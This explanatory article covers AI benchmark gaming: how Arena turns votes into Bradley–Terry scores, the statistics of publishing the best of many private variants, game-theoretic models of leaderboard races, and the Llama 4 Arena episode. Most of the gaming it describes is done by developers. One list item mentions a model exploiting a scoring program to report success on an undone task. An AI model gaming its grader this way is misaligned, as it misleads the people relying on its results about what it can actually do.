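# Gaming of AI Benchmarks, and the Controls Against It: Style Control, Held-Out Judges and Disclosure

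## How benchmarks and preference arenas produce a score

Benchmark gaming means raising an AI model's score on a test in ways that do not improve the ability the test is meant to measure, whether or not this breaks a rule. Most of the models involved are large language models (LLMs), which learn from very large amounts of text and respond to requests, or prompts, that users type in. Evaluators try to counter gaming by adjusting scores for the style of the answers, keeping some tests and graders out of developers' reach, and asking developers to disclose how they obtained a score.

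A benchmark is a set of tasks plus a rule for turning a model's answers into a score, usually the percentage of tasks done correctly or a rating relative to other models. People mainly use the score to predict how the model would do on similar tasks. If a model solves 90% of a set of school mathematics problems, for example, they infer that it would solve most other problems of that kind, and the benchmark is useful only to the extent that this inference is correct.

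A high rank is valuable to a developer. Buyers choose models from public leaderboards (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026, *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*). Benchmarks also influence research directions and funding decisions, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025). The most influential ranking comes from Arena, a website that opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. Arena is a preference arena, where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote, and the site ranks the models from those votes. The Next Web (2026) described its leaderboard as the "de facto scorecard" for the most advanced models.

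Arena has built a large business on this. Its chief executive, Angelopoulos, said in *$100M in eight months* that annualized revenue had passed $100 million within eight months of launching its paid service for companies. Roof and Drew, in *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*, listed OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft among its customers. So some of the firms with the most to gain from a high ranking also pay the company that ranks them. That does not show favouritism, but it is a reason to read the site's rules closely.

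### Three ways to grade an answer

One way to grade a model is to check its answers against a key. For a multiple-choice question, a program compares the model's choice with the correct one. For a coding task, it runs the model's code and checks the results against prepared test cases. This is the cheapest way to grade, and anyone can repeat the tests, which is partly why they were still the most common kind when Chiang, Zheng and colleagues surveyed the field in *Chatbot Arena* (2024). The paper also lists their weaknesses: the questions are not open-ended, many real tasks have no single right answer, and a fixed set of questions can leak into the text that models learn from.

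A person or a language model has to judge the quality of responses to open-ended requests, such as requests for a letter or advice. A language model used this way is called an LLM judge. Human judgments are very costly to collect, and the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) presents the LLM judge as a scalable way to approximate them. AlpacaEval, an early benchmark of this type, used a fixed set of prompts and OpenAI's GPT-4 as the judge. Arena-Hard uses 500 fixed prompts and an LLM judge, with no human labels.

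Preference arenas return to human judges and replace fixed questions with new prompts from visitors, which makes the test much harder to leak in advance. Without fixed questions, though, nobody checks the answers against the truth, and a voter who cannot tell whether an answer is correct can still prefer it. Chiang and colleagues did find good agreement between the crowd's votes and those of expert raters, using data through January 2024.

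### From a vote to a ranking

A visitor to Arena types any prompt, and the site picks two models and shows their answers side by side as Model A and Model B. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for Model A, Model B, a tie or "both are bad". Each such comparison is called a battle. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, and Arena's *FAQ* states that votes cast once the names are visible do not count towards the ranking. Because an answer could reveal a model's identity by mentioning its maker, the site's designers used keywords to filter out conversations that contain the names of models or companies.

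Some models in the arena are unreleased and appear under code names. Often they are variants, or versions of one model that the developer is still choosing between. Only the developer sees the scores from this private testing. According to Arena's policy document, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, every battle includes at least one publicly available model, and a model needs at least 1,000 votes, typically more, to appear on the leaderboard.

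How do millions of votes on scattered pairs become one list? A plain win rate would flatter any model that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model instead, a statistical model that gives each competitor one number, its strength, and assumes that the difference between two strengths determines the chance of winning. If model A has strength a and model B has strength b, then

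P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

where e is about 2.718. With equal strengths the chance is one half, and it climbs towards 1 as a pulls away from b. A computer then searches for the set of strengths under which the votes actually cast would have been most probable. Arena began with Elo ratings, the system familiar from chess, which update after every game and so give recent games more weight. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), an update from the research group that then ran the site, explained the change to Bradley–Terry: chess players improve or decline, whereas most of the models on the site stay as they are, so the order of the games should not matter. A tie, in that version, counts as half a win and half a loss.

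The published number, the Arena score, is this strength on a more readable scale, on which 400 points mean ten-to-one odds. *Foundation Model Engineering* gives the formula in points, here with A and B standing for the two scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

A lead of 17 points gives odds of 10^(17/400), or about 1.10 to 1, which is a 52% chance of winning. A lead of 38 points gives about 55%, 100 points about 64%, and 400 points about 91%. Adding points multiplies the odds, so if A leads B by 100 and B leads C by 100, A leads C by 200 and should win about 76% of the time, even if A and C have never met. The model can therefore rank hundreds of competitors without playing every pair, but it relies on the assumption that preferences combine in this way.

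An Arena score shows how a model compares with other models, not whether its answers are good in absolute terms, because adding 500 points to every model's score would change no prediction. Chen and colleagues found that voters had become harder to please. In fourteen pairs of models that had not changed between 2023 and 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose in every pair, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Yet the order of the models did not change, and across the unchanged pairs in their data, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend in 2024.

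A score has a margin of error because it comes from a limited number of votes. LMArena's published ranking code computes 95% confidence intervals, which means that if the site repeated the vote many times, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the model's true strength. Halving the width of the interval takes roughly four times as many votes. In mid-November 2026, Arena gave Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 1526 points, plus or minus 10, on 4,273 votes, and Gemini 4 Argon 1522, plus or minus 5, on 20,779 votes. A four-point lead means a 50.6% chance of winning a head-to-head vote, and the Chinese technology outlet IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) reported the two as tied for first.

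The site prints a rank spread beside each rank, giving the best and worst places compatible with the intervals. Under Arena's rule, a model's worst possible place is one plus the number of models whose upper limit is above its own lower limit. Carbon's lower limit was 1516. Two other models had upper limits above that, Argon at 1527 and the third model, Meta's Muse Wonder, at 1517. The fourth model's upper limit was 1513. Carbon's spread therefore ran from first to third.

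These margins matter because the top models' scores are so close. On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) ranked 427 models on 9,241,799 votes, and 34 points separated the first, at 1,527, from the fifteenth, at 1,493. A gain of 38 points would have moved the fifteenth model past the first, though a user comparing answers one pair at a time would hardly notice the difference. The interval accounts only for random variation in the votes. If a developer has inflated a score, more votes of the same kind will only make the estimate of that inflated score more precise.

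### Goodhart's law

The general problem is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, he remarked that a pattern seen in statistics tends to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Most people know the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 version: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Singh and colleagues quote Goodhart and apply Strathern's wording to leaderboards.

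Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between results on Arena-Hard and those on Arena itself, so a developer could reasonably use the cheap automatic test to predict the expensive human one. But when Singh and colleagues trained a model on Arena conversations and its Arena-Hard results rose sharply, Arena objected that this showed nothing about how the model would fare with human voters. The objection is fair, but by making it Arena also concedes that the correlation may not hold once somebody trains for the test.

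A model developer optimises against a metric by making many changes, such as to the training data, the length and layout of answers, or the choice of which version to release, and keeping the ones that raise the score. Any benchmark score reflects ability, the quirks of the test and some luck, so a developer who looks only at the total will select for all three. Even a team that has no intent to deceive and sincerely wants a better model applies the pressure that Goodhart described when it uses the leaderboard to check its progress.

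### The routes to a higher score

A score can rise without a matching rise in ability in at least these ways:

- Choosing among variants: the developer tests several versions and releases the one that scores best.
- Contamination: the training data contain the test's questions or answers.
- Training on the test task: the developer trains for the benchmark's kind of question and format, without using its actual questions.
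- Styling answers for voters or judges: the model learns to write at the length, and with the headings and lists, that graders tend to reward.
- Manipulating votes: people or automated accounts vote for a model that they have learned to recognise.
- Exploiting the scoring program: the model finds a way to make the automatic tests report success on a task it has not done.
- Selective reporting: the developer publishes the favourable results and leaves out the rest.

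Contamination and training on the test task are easy to confuse, but they call for different checks. Contamination means that test questions appeared in the training data. The advantage is largest on those questions, so an evaluator can detect it by writing new questions of the same type and checking whether the score falls. Training on the test task is like having a student practise on past exam papers. The model gets better at that type of question, including questions that were not in its training data, so new questions in the same format will not reveal the problem. It is unclear whether the model has learned the subject itself. A developer can therefore truthfully report that no test question appeared in the training data and still have a score that overstates what the model can do elsewhere.

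Several of these routes break no rule. Arena's policy lets developers test multiple variants before release, and Meta tested 27 before releasing its Llama 4 models. But a developer that wants a score on the board before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it intends to release, and Arena removes the model if the two differ. Contamination can happen by accident, because public test questions appear on the internet, where training text also comes from. Training a model on the type of task a benchmark tests is a normal part of development. Vote manipulation is harder to excuse, and Chiang and colleagues described an early statistical check for it, which compares a new voter's choices with earlier voters' judgments of the same pairs.

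Some ways of raising a score also improve the product, so benchmark gaming is hard to define by the act alone. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that developers normally finish with several candidate models of similar quality and have to pick one. A clear layout helps many readers, but a preference for it can also lead voters to choose a weaker answer over a better one. Arena therefore offers style control, a statistical adjustment for the length and formatting of answers. Training on coding problems may well make a model better at programming. In each case, part of the gain may be real, and the dispute is over how much.

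Arena firmly defends testing before release. The Decoder quotes Arena's statement that if such testing helps developers to satisfy millions of people's preferences, this is "a positive thing", and Arena's reply to Singh and colleagues maintains that any non-trivial boost must come from substantial improvements to the model. Singh and colleagues had submitted two identical copies of one model and received scores of 1069 and 1052, the 17-point gap in the worked example. Arena correctly answered that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. But a developer who may publish whichever score is higher still benefits from that noise, at least until new votes average it out.

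## Theory: picking the best of many variants, and competing for rank

Developers can gain by testing many variants and publishing the best score. Probability theory can quantify this gain, which depends on how many variants they test and how widely the scores vary. Game theory, which studies decisions whose payoff depends on what others decide, helps answer whether developers competing for places on a leaderboard ever have a reason to stop training for it.

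### The best of N scores

Suppose a developer tests N variants that voters like equally well. Each measured score is the same true score plus a random error, because each variant meets different voters and prompts. Let F(x) be the chance that one measured score falls below some value x. The chance that all N scores fall below x is F(x)^N, which is smaller than F(x) wherever F(x) lies between 0 and 1. High values are therefore more likely for the best of the N scores than for any single one. Singh and colleagues prove in an appendix that the expected gain is

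E[best] − E[typical] = ∫ (F(x) − F(x)^N) dx

and that it is positive for two or more variants whenever the scores vary at all. The proof does not depend on the shape of the distribution, or on what the developer intended.

The size of the gain does depend on the shape. Errors that come from thousands of votes closely follow the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and for that distribution

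expected gain = σ × m_N

Here σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores scatter, and m_N is the average value of the largest of N draws, in standard deviations. m_N is 1.54 for 10 variants, 2.00 for 27 and 2.25 for 50, so going from 10 tests to 50 adds less than going from one test to three. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) uses the same expression for the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder in an auction tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize.

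On Arena, σ follows from the number of votes. For evenly matched opponents, Singh and colleagues derive

σ = 347.4 / √(number of votes)

in Arena points. The formula agrees with the margins that the site prints: for Gemini 4 Carbon's 4,273 votes it gives a 95% interval of plus or minus 10.4 points, against the printed 10. With 3,000 votes σ is 6.3 points, so the best of 50 equal variants should score about 14 points above their shared true strength. Singh and colleagues put this at 17.7, because they use √(2 ln N) in place of m_N. That approximation is too high at these numbers (2.80 instead of 2.25 when N is 50).

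The 14-point inflation shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive after release, because those votes are as likely to be unlucky as lucky. If Arena keeps the 3,000 earlier votes in the calculation, 2,000 new ones cut the inflation to about 9 points, and 10,000 cut it to about 3. In its reply to Singh and colleagues, Arena planned to mark a score as "provisional" until 2,000 fresh votes had come in, if more than 10 models had been tested in parallel. By this arithmetic, more than half of the inflation would remain when the label was removed, unless Arena also dropped the old votes.

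### Variants that really differ

Real variants are seldom equal. Developers train them on different data or with different settings, and voters will like some better than others. The measured scores then scatter for two reasons, and the variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add:

σ_total² = σ_true² + σ_noise²

Singh and colleagues use a true spread of 20 points as an example. Combined with the 6.3 points of noise from 3,000 votes, this gives a total spread of about 21 points. The best of 27 variants then scores about 42 points above the average variant.

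*Decision System Engineering* defines the reliability of a score as the share of its variance that comes from true quality. Here the reliability is 400/440, or 0.91, so on average 91% of the winner's lead over the typical variant is real. With new votes, the lead should shrink by about 4 points, to about 38.

| Variants tested | Gain if all are equal (fades) | Gain if true spread is 20 points | Part of that gain that lasts |
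|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 12 | 11 |
| 10 | 10 | 32 | 29 |
| 27 | 13 | 42 | 38 |
| 50 | 14 | 47 | 43 |

Luck contributes less when the variants differ than when they are equal (4 points against 13 for 27 variants), because the true differences mostly determine which variant wins. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) reaches a similar result for several models scored on the same data. The bias builds up early, while the models are close, and becomes negligible once one is clearly ahead.

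But the lasting gain is in how much Arena's voters prefer the model, which is not the same as its ability. Suppose, for illustration, that the 20-point spread combines a 10-point spread in general ability with an independent 17-point spread in how appealing the answers look. Each component contributes to the winner's lead in proportion to its share of the variance. The best of 27 variants then gains about 9.5 points from ability, 28.5 from appeal and 4 from luck, and new votes remove only the 4 from luck. The developer has unintentionally selected mostly for appeal, because the variants differed most in appeal. If the two spreads were swapped, most of the gain would come from ability, but the vote totals would look the same.

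### Eleven points or a hundred

The second version of the preprint by Singh and colleagues puts the gain from private testing at about 100 points for 10 variants in a summary of findings, but at about 50 points for 20 variants in the main text and an appendix. These figures can't describe the same simulation, because fewer tests can't produce a larger gain. Dividing each gain by m_N gives the spread of scores it requires, about 65 points for the first and 27 for the second. The smaller gain fits the method in the appendix, whose formula gives 51 points for 20 variants with a true spread of 20 (the exact expected maximum gives 39). The larger one is probably left over from the first version, because Arena disputed a claim of "100+ points" in its reply. Neither figure appears in the abstract published in 2025 by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, or in the slides that Singh and colleagues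 prepared for the conference.

Arena objected that the simulation drew scores from bell curves with a mean of 1200 and an arbitrary variance, so the choice of variance determined the result. The objection is correct, because nothing in the simulation measures how much a real company's variants differ. Arena's own analysis found a gain of around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks to zero as new votes arrive. This is close to the 14 points that sampling error alone produces in the calculation above. That calculation would give 11 points if the noise level were 4.9 points instead of 6.3.

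The two sides measure different sources of variation. Arena measures random variation in the votes and finds it small and temporary. Singh and colleagues also include true differences between variants, which account for nearly all of their 50 points and would remain however many votes were collected. Each estimate is roughly right for what it covers. Arena argues that the rest of the gain is real improvement, which is true to the extent that appeal to voters tracks ability. We can't determine that extent from the selection calculations alone.

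Picking the best of many variants is also unfair, even if the whole gain is real, because the leaderboard then compares one company's best model with another's typical one. Singh and colleagues simulate two model families and show that the weaker one can rank higher if it gets many private tests and the stronger one gets a single submission. If the variants' true scores have a spread of 20 points, a developer who tests 27 variants can make up an average deficit of 42 points against a rival who submits one variant picked blindly.

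Theory can be used to calculate the gain from picking the best variant, but only if the spread of the variants' scores is known. To estimate that spread, someone would have to publish the scores of a whole batch of variants from one developer. The live test by Singh and colleagues included only one pair of variants that differed, which is too little data for a good estimate. A reader who knew the number of variants and their scores could also correct the published figure, by shrinking the winner's lead in proportion to the reliability of the scores, but developers who test privately disclose neither the number nor the scores.

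### The same luck at the top of every leaderboard

A leaderboard selects a winner even if every developer submits a single model, because the leader is whichever entrant has the highest measured score. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated how much luck this selection adds to top scores on 14 benchmarks. One was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks, on which they compared 173 entries. They drew a random sample of 268 tasks, allowing repeats, ranked all the entries on it, and measured how far the winner's score on the sample exceeded its score on the full set. They repeated this 5,000 times and scaled the average excess to the full 500 tasks.

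Two models shared the lead at 79.2%, and the correction lowers both to 78.3%. The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those rises were smaller than this 0.9-point correction. Each of the two leaders came first in only about 30% of the draws, and the third-placed model came first in 26%. Across the 14 benchmarks, the correction ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

To check the correction, Xu and colleagues ranked the models on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescored them on the other half. The correction cut the average error in the leader's score from 2.38 points to 0.73. Seven of the 2025 records were gains too small to distinguish from chance with 500 tasks, but they may still be real, since the previous record-holder had also come first partly through luck. Keeping the questions secret would not reduce this luck, which comes from the limited number of tasks.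 The correction accounts only for entries on the leaderboard, so it would miss the luck added by any unpublished variants behind an entry.

### A game without a resting point

Picking the best of many variants requires only a developer who prefers a higher score. *Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) models developers who also respond to one another. Its game has one designer, who runs the benchmark, and several developers, each with a model of fixed underlying quality, θ. The developers know each other's θ, but the designer does not.

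The designer moves first and chooses how much tuning every model will receive before the test, an amount written Δ. An ordinary benchmark has Δ = 0. The developers then decide, all at the same time, how much effort e to put into training for this particular test. A model's score is v(θ, Δ + e), and a developer's payoff is the reward for its rank minus the cost of its effort:

payoff = R_rank − c(e)

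Rewards depend only on rank, so a narrow win earns as much as a large one. Each additional unit of effort costs a developer at least as much as the one before.

Chen, Zhang and Hardt make three assumptions about the score function. A better model scores higher at equal effort. More effort raises the score, with diminishing returns, up to a ceiling. The extra effort a weaker model needs to match a stronger one does not shrink as the target score rises.

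A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. An example with two developers shows why this game tends not to have one. Suppose first place is worth 100 units of effort and second place is worth nothing, and the weaker developer can pass the stronger with 10 units. If neither trains for the test, the weaker developer will put in the 10 units to win first place. The stronger then has reason to retake the lead with a little effort of its own, which leaves the weaker putting in 10 units for second place. If the weaker gives up, the stronger can stop too, and both are back where they began. If the weaker escalates instead, the stronger can respond with no more extra effort than the weaker added.

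The general proof runs up the table from the bottom. Chen, Zhang and Hardt first show that in any equilibrium the order must follow quality. The last-placed developer then gains nothing from effort that leaves it last, so it makes none. The developer one place higher beats it without effort, so it makes none either, and the same reasoning applies all the way to the top. The only possible equilibrium is therefore one in which nobody trains for the test. It holds only if, for every rank r below the first,

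c(e_r) ≥ R_(r−1) − R_r

where e_r is the effort needed to pass the model one place above. If overtaking is cheaper than the reward at even one rank, the game has no equilibrium.

This makes leaderboards unstable when scores are close together. Scores are close on old tests that nearly every model passes and on new tests that nearly every model fails, so a small gain on either changes the order. The pressure to gain rank also depends on how rewards are distributed. It is strongest at the top of the table if only first place is rewarded, and between tenth and eleventh place if the top ten share the rewards equally. Rewards that decline gradually from rank to rank weaken the pressure everywhere.

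The result is narrower than the abstract's statement that current benchmarks have no equilibrium. It depends on overtaking requiring little effort relative to the reward, and Chen, Zhang and Hardt measure the effort but have to assume a value for the reward. It also covers only pure strategies, in which each developer chooses a fixed amount of effort. Such contests can have equilibria in which developers randomise their effort, and a weaker model would then sometimes finish first. The theory's finding that a stable leaderboard ranks models in the right order does not extend to that case.

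### How equal tuning changes the game

The designer cannot set the rewards, which come from customers and the press, but can change how much effort it takes to overtake a rival. In tune-before-test, the evaluator gives every model the same extra training on examples of the task before scoring it. This moves all the models to the flatter part of their curves, where further training raises scores less and a developer who has already trained for the test has less of an advantage.

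Chen, Zhang and Hardt prove that the effort needed to overtake never falls as Δ rises. Once Δ is large enough that this effort at least equals the reward for overtaking at every rank, the game has an equilibrium in which nobody trains for the test and the ranking follows θ. Under their tie-breaking rule, this is the only equilibrium.

Their case study used Winogrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, and Qwen2.5, a family of models in several sizes from the Chinese company Alibaba. They used size as a proxy for quality, trained each model on the benchmark's own training set with eight examples per step, and fitted a curve to its accuracy. With no tuning by the evaluator, 18 further steps by a developer were enough to change the ranking. After the evaluator had tuned every model for 3,000 steps, changing the ranking would take a developer at least 384,668 further steps, or about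 three million examples. Much less tuning might be enough to deter developers from trying. If moving up a place were worth 1,000 steps of effort to a developer, about 4 steps of tuning by the evaluator would be a sufficient deterrent, even for the two models whose order is hardest to protect.

The figure of 384,668 comes from the fitted curves, not from a training run of that length. Near a test's maximum score, a small error in a curve changes the estimate enormously, so the exact number is unreliable, but it is so much larger than 18 that the direction of the difference is hard to doubt.

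The choice of models also favours the theory. Models in the same family from one company share most of their training, so the larger would be expected to do better at every level of effort. Models from different companies may have curves that cross, so that the one ahead before tuning is behind after it. The assumptions about the score function then fail, and it is unclear which ranking is right. Chen, Zhang and Hardt acknowledge a related problem: tuning during the evaluation may make it hard to separate how well a model generalises from how well it adapts.

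The theory also assumes that each model has a single underlying quality. The paper cites evidence that one general factor accounts for much of the variation in scores across benchmarks, and it shows that the game also works with several abilities if the benchmark gives each a fixed weight. But the weights then determine which model ranks first. Say model A rates 9 for coding and 5 for writing, and model B rates 6 and 7. With equal weights, A leads by 7.0 to 6.5. If writing counts for 70%, B leads by 6.7 to 6.2. Tune-before-test could make either ranking stable, but neither would rank the models by general quality. A stable leaderboard can therefore still be a poor guide for a buyer whose needs differ from its weights.

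The method also needs task data to tune on and a way to tune every entrant. A preference arena has no training set for whatever its visitors ask, and a company that keeps its model on its own servers would have to let the evaluator train it there.

### When some of the effort is real

In the game above, quality is fixed before play begins, so effort can only distort the ranking. *Performance Manipulation* (Qiu, Yu and Xu, 2026) studies contests in which entrants choose between two kinds of effort. Creative effort, such as devising a new method, improves the result more for people with greater expertise. Mechanistic effort, such as trying thousands of settings, improves the result equally for everyone. The organiser wants creative effort but sees only the overall result.

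Qiu, Yu and Xu compare entrants in the contest with one who has no rivals. Competition leads weaker entrants, but not stronger ones, to put too much into mechanistic effort. Weaker entrants get less from an hour of creative work, so mechanistic effort gives them a better chance of moving up. If AI tools make mechanistic effort productive enough, everyone relies on it and the results no longer show who is good.

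Their evidence comes from nearly 1,500 programs that people submitted to Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions, before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. A language model counted the creative and mechanistic techniques in each program. In the regression analysis, stronger contestants used roughly 50% more creative techniques than weaker ones, but about the same number of mechanistic ones. This fits the idea that routine tuning makes up a larger share of a weak entrant's work. It does not show that weak entrants do more routine tuning in absolute terms. Nor does it show that competition caused the difference, since nobody observed the same people without rivals. The data also do not test whether AI companies behave like individual contestants.

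The two theories disagree about rewards. Qiu and colleagues find that concentrating rewards on the top performers reduces manipulation, but in the game of Chen, Zhang and Hardt, a large gap between neighbouring ranks sets off the race. The results differ because only Qiu and colleagues let entrants respond to a bigger prize by doing better work. Advice about prizes therefore depends on how easily a developer can turn money into real ability before the next ranking, which neither paper measures for AI companies.

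*Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) goes further and treats training for a benchmark as potentially useful. It analyzes a contest in which two laboratories choose how much effort to put into each of several abilities. Their scores include random noise, and the higher score wins the larger prize. Users get only the winner's model. How much they benefit depends on how the benchmark's designer weights the test items, because those weights direct the laboratories' effort. If the items reflect what users need, training for the benchmark is close to training for actual use.

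Competition also changes how a designer should treat noisy items. The formula for the best weights with one laboratory contains a term for that laboratory's aversion to risk, but with two laboratories a different quantity replaces it. When that quantity is negative, noise is plausibly a reason to favour an item, because it weakens a race in which both laboratories spend too much and users see the work of only one.

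### How many tests a developer would have to train on

Many benchmarks combine dozens of smaller tests, so a developer who wants to cheat has to choose which ones to train on. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) treats this as election fraud. Each test is a voter who ranks the models, and the leaderboard adds up the votes. Deliberately training a model on a test's data, known as contamination, corresponds to bribing that voter to rank the model first.

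They prove that finding the cheapest sufficient set of bribes is NP-hard under two common rules for combining the results, so no known method solves every case quickly. One of these rules is the mean win rate, the share of rival models that a model beats, averaged over the tests. The proof offers little protection in practice because it concerns the worst case, fast approximate methods exist, and a developer can use any sufficient set it can afford, even if it isn't the cheapest.

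Gordienko and colleagues therefore also calculated how many tests each model would need on two real leaderboards, treating each model in turn as the cheat. The table gives the number for the median model.

| Leaderboard | Ranking by average score | Ranking by mean win rate |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects (22 models) | 16 subjects (28%) | 44.5 subjects (78%) |
| BIG-Bench Hard, 24 reasoning tasks (4,507 models) | 13 tasks (54%) | 22 tasks (92%) |

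The win rate is harder to rig than a plain average because it ignores margins. A model that jumps from 40% to nearly 100% on one subject can offset small deficits on many others in a plain average, but its win rate rises only according to how many models it passes on that subject. The win rate also ignores margins that reflect real ability, so a model that is far better on one task gets no more credit than one that is barely better.

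These counts probably overstate the protection at the top of the ranking, where it matters most. The median on BIG-Bench Hard describes a middling model among thousands, and a model already near the top has fewer rivals to pass. The calculation also assumes that training on one test leaves scores on the others unchanged. If training on one set of mathematics questions also raises scores in related subjects, a developer needs to train on fewer tests than the table shows.

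## Records from a live leaderboard: Llama 4 and private testing on Arena

Developers who test privately rarely disclose how many variants they tried, but some of this information came out in spring 2025. Meta launched its Llama 4 models with an Arena score from a version nobody could download. Singh and colleagues also published an audit that counted the unreleased models companies were testing on the site.

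### The Llama 4 launch

On 5 April 2025, Meta released two models that anyone could download, Llama 4 Scout and the larger Llama 4 Maverick. Meta's launch post, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), promoted Maverick as good value for its performance, "with an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". The score ranked second. It was higher than GPT-4o's, from OpenAI, and slightly below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*.

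The experimental chat version was not the model that Meta had released. Testers soon noticed, heise online reported, and the version's name on Arena described it as optimised for conversation. Several testers also found that Maverick performed very differently on other platforms, even with Meta's recommended system prompt, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Meta's post disclosed, in the same sentence as the score, that it came from an experimental version. But the post did not explain how that version differed or give an Arena score for the downloadable model.

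Arena responded in a statement, which the programmer Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog on 8 April. Arena wrote that Meta had not interpreted the rules as Arena expects developers to, and that Meta should have said more plainly that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena also published more than 2,000 head-to-head battles, with the prompts, answers and votes. The Decoder noted that Llama 4's answers in these battles were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons.

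Arena then tested the released Maverick, which stood in 32nd place on 12 April. The 30-place drop may exaggerate the difference between the two versions, because many models on the board have similar scores. The Decoder pointed this out and added that an older model, Qwen 2.5, ranked above Anthropic's widely used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Still, the two Mavericks came from the same developer at the same time, so comparing them comes unusually close to measuring what tuning for voters can do. Meta did not publish how it had made the experimental version, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gap came from answer style (the experimental version still ranked fifth under style control), other training or luck in choosing a variant.

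The released Maverick did fairly well on tests with answer keys. Artificial Analysis, a company that combines seven such tests into one index, gave it 49 points, against 50 for GPT-4o and 53 for DeepSeek's V3. The company later began accepting multiple-choice answers phrased as "The best answer is A", which raised Maverick's score to 50 and Scout's from 36 to 43.

The released Maverick was weak on long documents. On a test by the fiction site Fiction.live, which asks about stories of up to 120,000 tokens (word fragments), it answered 28.1% of the questions correctly at the greatest length. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model just above the experimental Maverick on Arena, answered 90.6% correctly. Arena's voters could not have discovered this weakness, because the site limited prompts to 12,000 characters, according to Singh and colleagues.

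### Meta's denial and LeCun's account

Some critics accused Meta of training Llama 4 on test questions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, then Meta's head of generative AI, replied that this was "simply not true and we would never do that". He said the uneven quality users reported came from services that had not yet set the models up properly.

Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, gave a different account of the benchmark results in a January 2026 interview with the *Financial Times*. He said that "results were fudged a little bit", as quoted in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. In the fuller quotation in Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*, he said the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results".

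Al-Dahle and LeCun could both be right. Al-Dahle denied contamination, while LeCun described selective reporting, which doesn't require leaked questions. A company can keep test questions out of its training data and still enter a different version of its model for each test. A buyer who sees the results side by side will assume that one model achieved them all, though perhaps no single version could.

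LeCun's account is limited as evidence. He was leaving to start his own company after open disagreements with Meta's leadership. He had also said that he had almost nothing to do with the company's language models after the first Llama, so he may have been repeating what colleagues told him. The published quotations do not specify which version was used for which test. Meta's launch post and Arena's statement independently confirm that the version tested on Arena was a special one, but LeCun is the only source for the claim about the other benchmarks.

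Arena described the experimental version as customised for human preference, and LeCun said the aim was better results, so Meta very likely tuned it to win votes. It is less clear whether Meta meant to deceive readers, because it labelled the version as experimental. If Meta hoped to gain from the confusion, it seems to have miscalculated. LeCun said that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved" and sidelined the whole generative AI organisation.

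### Counting private variants

One embarrassing launch can't show whether other developers do the same. Singh and colleagues looked for a wider pattern in about 2 million battles, covering 243 public models from 42 developers. They drew on four kinds of record:

- about 2 million past battles from April 2023 to January 2025, nearly all from data that Arena had published
- 5,800 battles that they collected from the live site between January and March 2025
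- about 197,000 prompts that Arena sent to models from the Canadian AI company Cohere between November 2024 and April 2025
- 14,300 entries from past versions of the leaderboard, from January 2024 to April 2025, with each model's score, licence and number of battles.

Unreleased models do not appear on the leaderboard, so Singh and colleagues counted private variants using the 5,800 live battles. They linked code names to companies by recording which models were playing and how the models answered questions about their identity. This method can overcount or undercount a company's variants. Models sometimes name the wrong maker because their training text includes other models' output, and the sample could have missed a variant that appeared in few battles.

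"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports 27 private variants from Meta, all in March 2025, the month before the Llama 4 launch. Google had 10, and Amazon came next. Reka, a small start-up, had one, and no academic laboratory had any. Meta had another 16 variants on Arena's leaderboard for questions about images, for a total of 43.

Cohere competes with these companies on Arena, and eight of the audit's thirteen authors work there or at its research arm. The paper discloses this and describes how the project began. In autumn 2024, Cohere's model Aya Expanse seemed to be appearing in unusually few battles. Its researchers asked Arena why, and during those discussions they learned that some developers were privately testing several variants. The conflict of interest matters most for the choice of what to measure and how to describe it, and less for the count of Meta's variants. Arena's reply disputed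 several other numbers in the paper but not that count.

Arena disputed the charge of favouritism. It said that any developer may submit as many public and private variants as it likes, as long as the site has capacity, and that large companies submit more because they build more models. It also said it had tested nine unreleased models, including image models, for Cohere itself since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. Singh and colleagues count four for Cohere between January and March, all part of their own experiment.

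Arena also rejected the claim that its policy was unstated, since it had published rules on 1 March 2024 for testing unreleased models. But in the same reply it promised that a future version would "explicitly state" that all developers may test multiple variants. The rules had therefore openly allowed private testing for a year without spelling out that developers could test many versions at once. A small laboratory could have read the policy and not realised that it was allowed to do what Meta did. Developers could therefore have had equal access under the rules and still used it as unequally as the audit found.

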